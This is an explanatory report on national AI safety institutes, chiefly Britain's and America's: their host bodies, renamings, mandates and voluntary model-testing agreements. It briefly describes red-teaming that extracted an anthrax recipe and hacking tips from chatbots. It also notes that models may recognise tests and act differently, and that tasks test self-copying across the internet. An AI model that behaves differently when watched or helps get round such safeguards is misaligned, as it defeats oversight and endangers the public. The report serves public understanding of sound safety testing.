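# National AI safety institutes: how they are structured, funded and staffed, and what leadership turnover does to their work

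## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It deals mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its staff try to find out what these models can do, especially whether one could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They report their findings to ministers, security agencies and often the company that built the model, but the institute generally cannot order a company to do anything. The staff also research ways to make AI safer and exchange methods with similar bodies abroad.

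Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023. Both governments have since renamed theirs, so the same institute can appear in the literature under different names. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 (Computing, *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*), and the United States did the same that June (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The US government now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026), and has renamed its institute again to match.

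| Short name | Official name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute (forerunner) | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK institute (forerunner) | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | February 2025 |
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
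| US institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | October 2026 |

### How an evaluation works

An institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of safeguards in which four experts at the UK institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then ran a program that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. Playing the attacker in this way is known as red-teaming. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. After a test, the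 testers send their results to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

In a capability test, by contrast, the tester gives the model a task of known difficulty and sees how far it gets. One of the UK institute's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. Many capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a score, which let testers compare models. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemical work.

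Some research requires human subjects. For example, the UK institute has run large experiments which found that talking with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions.

If a team testing a model's safeguards extracts an anthrax recipe, it has proved that the safeguards can fail, but if it gets nothing after a week, it has shown only that it couldn't break them with its methods in that time. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which the UK institute studies as a separate research problem. If models do this often, a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems.

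Outside critics have gone further. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) relays two objections from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation: people can game red-teaming and benchmarks, and testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many settings where people will use it. The second objection is fair, and it matters a good deal for harms such as unfair treatment of job applicants. It matters less for the risks that the institutes put first, since a working recipe for a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting.

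### Why a government would want its own testers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams, so one could reasonably ask what government testers add.

The usual argument for having a government body test AI models is that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the UK institute, told The New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A company that finds a serious fault shortly before a launch has to decide whether to delay the launch to fix it, and outsiders cannot see how it made that decision. The UK institute reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is decent evidence that in-house testing misses problems, even though the institute has an interest in showing that it is useful.

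Governments also know things that companies don't. A tester judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous has to know which steps of the work are hard and which details are still secret, and intelligence and defence agencies hold much of that knowledge. The UK institute recruits partly from British intelligence, and Araujo and colleagues thought that access to sensitive information from other agencies was one advantage of being inside government. They also suggested that companies may be more willing to give an official body access to their models because they expect tougher rules if they refuse.

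An institute can also compare models from different companies, which no single developer is well placed to do. The AI Security Institute measured how far openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models that had come out four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister judging how long a dangerous capability will stay in a few companies' hands needs a number like that from someone who doesn't sell either kind of model.

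Ministers also want the testers' advice. In October 2026, the UK institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The following month, the institute's directors wrote an open letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

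This still requires trust, but some of it moves from the company to the institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on institutional faith when they could ask for verifiable evidence. By that standard the institutes do only moderately well. The UK institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, and its researchers do not learn how developers train and build the top models. Some of the secrecy is plainly necessary, since a full account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a model would teach readers to do it. But it means that the public often has to take the testers' word, much as the testers have to take the companies' word about training.

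### Regulators, standards bodies, funders and the EU AI Office

A national AI safety institute works by agreement, unlike a regulator, which can demand documents, ban a product and punish a company that disobeys. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its official tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include "voluntary agreements" with developers and the evaluation of capabilities that may threaten national security. The British institute has no regulatory power either. In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the White House settled the details of new tests of hacking ability and kept them voluntary, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests,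 White House official says* (2026).

People disagree about whether this is a weakness or a sensible design. Araujo and colleagues lean towards sensible design, because a body that imposes no penalties needs less procedure, stays small and quick, and gives companies less reason to withhold information. They also note that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may go easy on them, and that a voluntary arrangement that appears to work can weaken support for binding rules. A regulator with its own testers might also write better rules. Much depends on whether companies would keep cooperating when the results hurt them.

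Standards bodies are more similar to AI safety institutes. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization write common technical rules through long consultation, and they are slow because they try to hear everyone. Institutes contribute to this work but don't finish it. For example, a good evaluation method can become the draft of a standard. The distinction is less clear in the US, where the institute's host body (the organisation it sits inside) is a standards agency and the institute helps industry write voluntary standards. In Britain, the standards job went to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

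An AI safety institute has to do testing itself, which distinguishes it from a research funder. The UK institute has more than a hundred technical staff who do this work. It also gives grants to outside scientists, but it would still be an AI safety institute if the grants stopped.

The EU AI Office is hard to classify. The European Commission, the EU's executive, launched it in 2024. It has an AI safety unit, treats evaluation of general-purpose models as core work and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, so by those activities it counts as one. But it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against the providers of general-purpose models. It can require documents from them, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Araujo and colleagues left it out of their core group for this reason, and it is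 probably simplest to describe it as a regulator with an institute inside it. The comparison is useful because a new government would find it harder to redirect an office with legal duties than an advisory team.

### The founding and the imitators

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses.) It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In explaining the institute's origins, Sunak himself gives more weight to a meeting at 10 Downing Street that year with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies the institute would test. They helped persuade the government that it needed an institute. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities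 were accelerating, with profound consequences for jobs, government and national security, and that the pace had surprised "even them".

In November Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The governments at the summit signed a declaration that expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems. These have remained among the main subjects of the institutes' testing.

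Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of institutes. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre the same month. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Whether to count China depends on how much government involvement an institute must have. Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024, while The New York Times in 2026 counted China among the countries with a similar institute.

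### The "first wave" of 2024 and what has changed since

The October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues is still the standard description of the model. It treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and finds that they shared three traits: they were technical bodies within government, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than responsibility for AI in general, and they had no regulatory powers. Their work covered research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were part of all three areas.

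The UK, US and Japanese institutes differed in practice. Only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work by then. The US institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. Japan's had said that it would not do its own research and development and would draw on others' methods.

Two years on, the British and American institutes are still technical government bodies without regulatory power, but their safety mandates have changed. British ministers told the UK Parliament in 2025 that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which is a narrower but recognisable idea of safety. The American mandate changed more. NIST's current task list for its institute still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, but it also includes assessing the state of international competition and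 guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The 2024 description did not cover lobbying against other countries' rules.

Some smaller findings are out of date. The US institute now publishes assessments too, including one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Institutes are also no longer limited to high-income countries, since India now has one.

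The study's one real forecast was partly right. Araujo and colleagues expected that a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting with France, might put innovation beside safety and so appeal to more countries. Innovation did move up the agenda, but the clearest case was a founding member, the United States, which added the word to its institute's name in 2025. The study also suggested that staying out of regulation had spared the institutes political complications. Since then, the United States has renamed its institute twice, and the United Kingdom has renamed its own. In July 2026 the UK government also moved its institute from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

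## Where the institutes sit in government

The UK institute moved to a new host body, the Cabinet Office, in July 2026. The people who run a host body can usually give the institute orders, set its budget and choose its head. Some of their other work, such as attracting AI companies to the country, can conflict with testing.

### The kinds of host body

Governments have put their institutes in quite different places.

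| Institute | Kind of host | Host body | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Standards agency | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST's director, the Commerce Secretary, the president |
| United Kingdom | Centre of government | Cabinet Office | The AI minister, the prime minister |
| Canada | Industry ministry | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The industry minister |
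| Australia | Industry ministry | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The industry minister |
| Japan | Promotion agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | The agency's managers, then ministers |
| South Korea | Public research body | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The research body's managers, then ministers |
| Singapore | University | Nanyang Technological University | The university, with the state as funder and partner |
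| France | Network | Existing public bodies, linked under the name INESIA | Each member's own superiors |
| India | Network | A hub under the electronics and IT ministry, with outside partners | The ministry for the hub; partners run themselves |
| European Union | Regulator | The European Commission's technology department | The Commission, within the AI Act |

The US institute is part of NIST, whose director reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the White House. NIST is a reasonable place to put AI testers because it specializes in measurement and doesn't regulate anyone. But the Commerce Department exists to promote American business, and the institute's role reflects that. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described the reformed institute to its outside advisory committee as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

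In Canada and Australia, the industry minister, who wants AI companies to invest, also supervises the institute that tests their products. The minister has good contacts in the companies and a reason to keep them happy, and both could affect the testers. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the Australian government opened an office of that name on 15 July 2026 to coordinate its agencies and write a national AI standard into law, including energy and water rules for large data centres. Australia now coordinates its agencies near the prime minister but still tests AI in the industry department, which is close to the opposite of what Britain did a week later.

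In Japan and South Korea, an agency sits between the minister and the institute. A minister who wants a different testing programme has to go through the managers of that agency, which has its own plans and habits. Japan's institute also has a council and a steering committee. This structure should slow any sudden change of direction. It probably slows urgent warnings too, since they have to go up through the same layers.

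Singapore's institute began in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, and works with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Ministers can steer it mainly through funding. If they lost interest, the centre could presumably return to its own research, which a team inside a ministry could not do. The disadvantage of being based at a university is distance from the intelligence agencies.

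A network like the French or Indian one is hard to redirect with a single decision, because its members have their own staff and superiors. But when a minister needs to know within days whether a new model is dangerous, no particular member is responsible for answering.

### Institutes without a statute

Neither the UK nor the US institute is established by statute, meaning a law passed by a legislature. Ministers and officials created both by decision, and their successors can undo that decision in the same way. When a statute creates a public body, it normally sets out what the body must do and who appoints its head, and a minister who wants to abolish the body has to go back to the legislature.

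The UK institute is legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024), given to job applicants, describes the institute as a directorate, or division, of the department and names the department, not the institute, as the legal controller of applicants' data. A directorate can employ people and sign contracts only as part of its department, so it has no separate legal status to protect it if ministers decide to break it up.

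Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, changed the UK institute's name by announcing it in a speech at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversaw his department to explain the change (Kyle, 2025), but the committee had no vote on it.

The American changes came from the top of government. NIST told its advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the 2025 reform "under the direction of President Trump". The 2026 renaming followed from Trump changing the government's term for AI. He did so on 29 September by executive order, an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

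A Commerce Secretary could close the institute the same way. NIST is safer because it exists under an act of Congress, but that act doesn't require NIST to keep any particular centre for testing AI. Congress could object, and it controls the funding. Some members have proposed bills that would establish the institute in law.

Britain once planned to do this too. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* records that, while the institute still had its original name, the government told a Commons committee it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its role. eWeek reported that the planned AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund and oversee but its own management runs from day to day.

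The government then became less committed to the promise. In July 2025, an MP asked whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the department that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute. When a similar question about binding regulatory functions was asked in the Lords that October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's scientific research. A year after Clark's answer, the institute moved closer to the prime minister, roughly the opposite of an arm's-length arrangement.

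The EU AI Office is better protected because its duties come from the AI Act. The Commission could rename the office or reorganize its units, but only the EU's legislators could remove those duties. But the Act doesn't guarantee the office good staff or an adequate budget.

### Britain closes its science department

Sunak created DSIT in 2023 to make the UK a science and technology superpower. The next government enlarged it in 2024 by moving in the Government Digital Service and other digital teams from the Cabinet Office, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and announced on his first full day that the department, then a little over three years old, would close, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026).

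Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, and most of the digital work moved to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the institute moved to the centre of government. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes to Parliament in a written statement on 21 July. She said they would take practical effect that same day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

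Official accounts differ slightly on where the AI Security Institute moved. Smith's statement and the fact sheet that followed named the Cabinet Office. Two days after the fact sheet, the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). The OPMC contains the prime minister's office and the core parts of the Cabinet Office, so the difference is probably loose wording rather than a second move. The institute's entry on the central government website, as of 18 November 2026, shows that it is formally part of the Cabinet Office.

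The footer of the institute's website still placed it within the science department in October. The same line appeared beneath the directors' letter to the prime minister when the institute posted it on 30 November, four months after the department closed. This looks like a template that nobody has fixed, since the home page carried recent research on Chinese models above the old footer. The government's page is a more reliable source for the institute's parent body.

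The move shortened the institute's reporting line to the prime minister. Previously, according to the AI Safety Institute's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the institute belonged to a group for AI and emerging technology under one of the department's directors general. Above the director general were the department's top civil servant and then the science secretary, who was responsible for the whole department. Now the responsible minister is Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends Cabinet. The OPMC's official head is Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant.

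The institute now also sits alongside an AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up in the OPMC to drive the government's AI strategy. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan. The Taskforce's job is to transform public services and increase growth. The same small group of people therefore promotes AI across the state and receives the institute's findings on what is wrong with it. The press release that launched the Taskforce is mostly about its two aims and has one sentence on the institute.

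Narayan's job is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. The minister's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, places the institute, the Taskforce and AI strategy under the Cabinet Office role, and AI policy, data infrastructure and the national computing resource for AI research under the business department role. Before July, the testers and the people who wrote AI policy worked in one department. If ministers decided to legislate on frontier models, the officials who drafted the bill would probably work in a different building from the officials who understood the tests.

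In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Dunlop makes this point as part of a wider case against the closure. Dunlop argues that DSIT could look at AI together with other technologies and digital government, and had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. A restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, salary alignment and lost working time. Dunlop also doubts that being at the centre of government guarantees results, because the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

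Most of that criticism is persuasive for the department as a whole, but it applies less to the institute. The institute moved as one unit, so it avoided the worst of the break-up, and it doesn't need to push hundreds of public bodies to buy new software. It mainly serves a few ministers, the security agencies and the AI companies. Losing its policy colleagues is still a real disadvantage.

The think tank's director, Hannah White, welcomed the OPMC itself as "long overdue", according to Markson. Her view is compatible with Dunlop's, since one can want a stronger prime minister's office and still doubt that AI policy belongs near it.

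### Who directs the US institute

The American arrangement is harder to determine because much of the public information about it comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

The institute is still formally part of NIST, whose head was also the institute's acting director in early November 2026. In October, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's "AI czar". Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These changes did not move the institute out of NIST, but they gave another powerful official a claim to coordinate its work.

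The Information, a technology news site, published the claims about co-management on 12 October, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed them. A senior Commerce Department official said that about six months earlier, around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that the administration now planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The same official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

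Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, and nobody disclosed who the three officials were. Both anonymous sources also had reason to favor their own side. The Commerce Department looks better if people think Lutnick invited the White House in, while the White House benefits if they think the department was failing to coordinate. The two accounts are broadly compatible, though, and each source was describing something their own side had done or planned.

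*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, gives a separate account from two former government officials. They said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the institute, but issued a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and continued American leadership.

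At least four people, some still in government and some retired from it, have described the White House taking a larger part in running the institute. That is probably right in general, but the details are much less certain. The word "informally" suggests that the transfer planned in October either had not happened by early November or had happened in some looser form. Only one person gave the April date. The institute also gained and lost a director within days that month, but Reuters draws no link between the two, and it would be rash to assume one.

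Even if every claim is true, the institute's legal position has not changed. NIST still hosts it, and Lutnick still has formal authority over it. Kratsios and Cairncross can direct its staff only as long as Lutnick and NIST allow it. They could lose that role after a quarrel, or gain full control of the institute, without anyone publishing an order.

### Independence and attention

Critics of the American arrangement fear that the White House will politicise technical judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact,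 and the administration has not said how it will monitor them. This gives the critics' fears some support, because a test result showing that self-policing had failed would be awkward for the office that received it.

Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible for a tiny division low in the hierarchy of a department that also handles trade. A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if somebody with power hears it in time, and the National Cyber Director is a better person to tell about a hacking risk than most Commerce Department officials. By early November, however, the institute still had no permanent director, and the benefits were still a prediction. The harm was also still a prediction, since nobody had publicly shown the White House altering a result.

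In September 2026 the British government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the Cabinet Office, the institute and other bodies jointly published new national measures against AI risks. In November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham, and his office published the letter, which suggests he was not trying to keep the institute out of public view.

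The move does not fully explain the institute's access to Downing Street, however. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, a year before the move, while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, Leung reported directly to both the prime minister and the science secretary.

Attention from the prime minister also doesn't make a body answerable to anyone else. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, the committee's chair complains that the request went unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026). The institute then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences. The reorganisation that July may excuse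 some of the delay.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Its position may become more delicate, because companies may be more careful about what they share with it if its testers work close to the people deciding whether to regulate.

Neither institute had much independence to lose. Kyle, who ran an ordinary department, could rename the British institute, and Lutnick could rewrite the American institute's job while it sat inside NIST. A more distant host mostly adds delay, because more officials have to agree before a politician's wish reaches the testers, and some of them may object. Britain gave up some of that delay openly, in a statement to Parliament, and anyone can look up the minister now responsible. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary is officially responsible,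 but if the anonymous accounts are right, the institute's staff may be taking instructions from somebody else.

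## Mandates and access to models

Politicians can tell an institute what to test, but neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to hand over a model. An institute's mission, legal powers and access to models can therefore change separately. Since 2025 politicians have rewritten both institutes' missions without adding to their powers. Access has depended on the companies and, in 2026, increasingly on the White House.

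### The three renamings

| Renaming | Kept | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Research on cyber-attacks, weapons, loss of control and AI's influence on people | A team on criminal misuse | Bias and freedom of speech |
| US, June 2025 | Voluntary agreements, model tests, guidance for industry | Assessing rival countries' models; opposing foreign regulation | Safety as the stated purpose |
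| US, October 2026 | All six tasks from 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |

Britain was the first to rename its institute. The UK government announced the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a team that would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", Computing reported.

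Kyle was mostly right, because the programme the AI Security Institute published under its new name is much wider than the focus on cybersecurity and crime that *Computing* expected. *Our Research Agenda* covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, science that could also be used to make weapons, criminal misuse, AI systems acting without human control, effects on society, and the manipulation of people. The institute's researchers had also recently built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, a risk that has little to do with ordinary crime.

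Dropping bias as a research subject was still a real cut. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had earlier promised to address a wider range of harms through the institute, and that somebody still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The institute's work on society might cover some of this, but civil servants will find it hard to propose projects on a subject that a minister has publicly ruled out.

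The American change of June 2025 went deeper. In May 2024 the Commerce Department had published a strategic vision for its institute based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A year later, in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

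Lutnick's department gave the renamed institute six tasks. Several were familiar, such as signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing models and writing security guidance. The new emphasis was on foreign rivals, and the institute was to evaluate adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and track which foreign systems people were adopting. It was also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

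The department had apparently considered a milder version. In late May 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the press release kept the word "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged, including international work. International work remained in the final list, but mainly as a way of defending American interests.

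MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. This is partly right, because the institute was interested in national security before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, the government set up TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from several agencies who test AI for national security risks. But under the 2025 list, testers are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A cautious manager could take that wording as a reason to avoid risks that nobody has demonstrated yet, such as losing control of a much more capable model.

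The October 2026 renaming changed almost nothing except wording. NIST now lists the same six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI", and refers to "NIST staff" where the 2025 list named its Information Technology Laboratory. According to NIST, the institute still produces guidance under the new name, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on how to measure the extra help a model gives its users.

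The new term might later change the institute's job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". If the definition covered only the most capable systems, officials could argue that the institute was no longer responsible for ordinary AI products. So far, only the June 2025 renaming has substantially changed the institute's job.

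### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office legal power to evaluate models without relying on providers to volunteer access. If the documents it demands from a provider are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. For either purpose, it can request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

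The Act's fines also apply to a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information, and can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

The EU AI Office's powers are much stronger than any in London or Washington, but they don't guarantee a test before release. Requests take time because the office has to give reasons and set a deadline. The AI Act also covers only models placed on the European market, so the office would probably have little power over a model that a company offered only to selected American customers.

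### How the voluntary agreements work

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one created a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

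In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

According to that announcement, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what it is able to do without having to trick it into answering. The results describe the model's abilities and not the product that customers will use, so somebody has to test that product's safeguards separately. Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, whose members include the Defense and Energy departments. The agreements allow testing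 in classified settings, where the specialists can presumably draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

The British arrangements are similar, though less of the detail is public. Leading companies voluntarily let the UK institute test models before release. To assess a new model's hacking ability, the institute's staff first run a quick suite of more than 80 automated tests. Cyber experts then test the model by hand, because automated tests often don't reveal everything it can do.

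Microsoft signed a British agreement alongside its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed its institute, but that agreement was about using AI to help the economy grow.

Neither American announcement includes a rule on who may publish the results. The institute can share a finding with the developer and other agencies without telling the public. ABC News reported that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The British institute's published agenda lists weapons-related science but gives no details of that work. A company might also insist on confidentiality, for good commercial reasons, before handing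 over an unreleased model.

The announcements also contain no penalty for a company that declines. An institute that doesn't get a model in advance can usually test it after launch as a paying customer. By then it is too late to have faults fixed before the public gets the model, and the institute probably won't get the version without safeguards. If the company sells the model only to approved customers, the institute may get no access at all.

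On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration added another voluntary arrangement when technology executives signed an accord on AI after a White House summit, the same day that Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing" under the accord. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

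Leading companies had already made voluntary promises under Biden, including to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the government's guidelines for tests. In early November, no monitoring had yet been announced for the 2026 accord, and the institute would be the obvious body to do it.

### The export licences of June 2026

The American government can make a company comply, but the powers to do so lie outside the institute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning.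 Legal commentators noted that export controls had never before restricted a live AI service.

The department worried that users could get around the safeguards in the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June it allowed some American companies to use Mythos again, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the permission covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on 1 July.

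The Commerce Department also hosts the US institute, and said in its 2025 statement on the renaming that the institute would work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles the department's export controls. It is unclear whether the institute's tests played any part in the June decision. Still, an American developer now knows that the department asking for a voluntary test can also cut off its foreign customers. The UK institute has nothing comparable, so "voluntary" means something rather different in the two countries.

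### The model that Britain did not get

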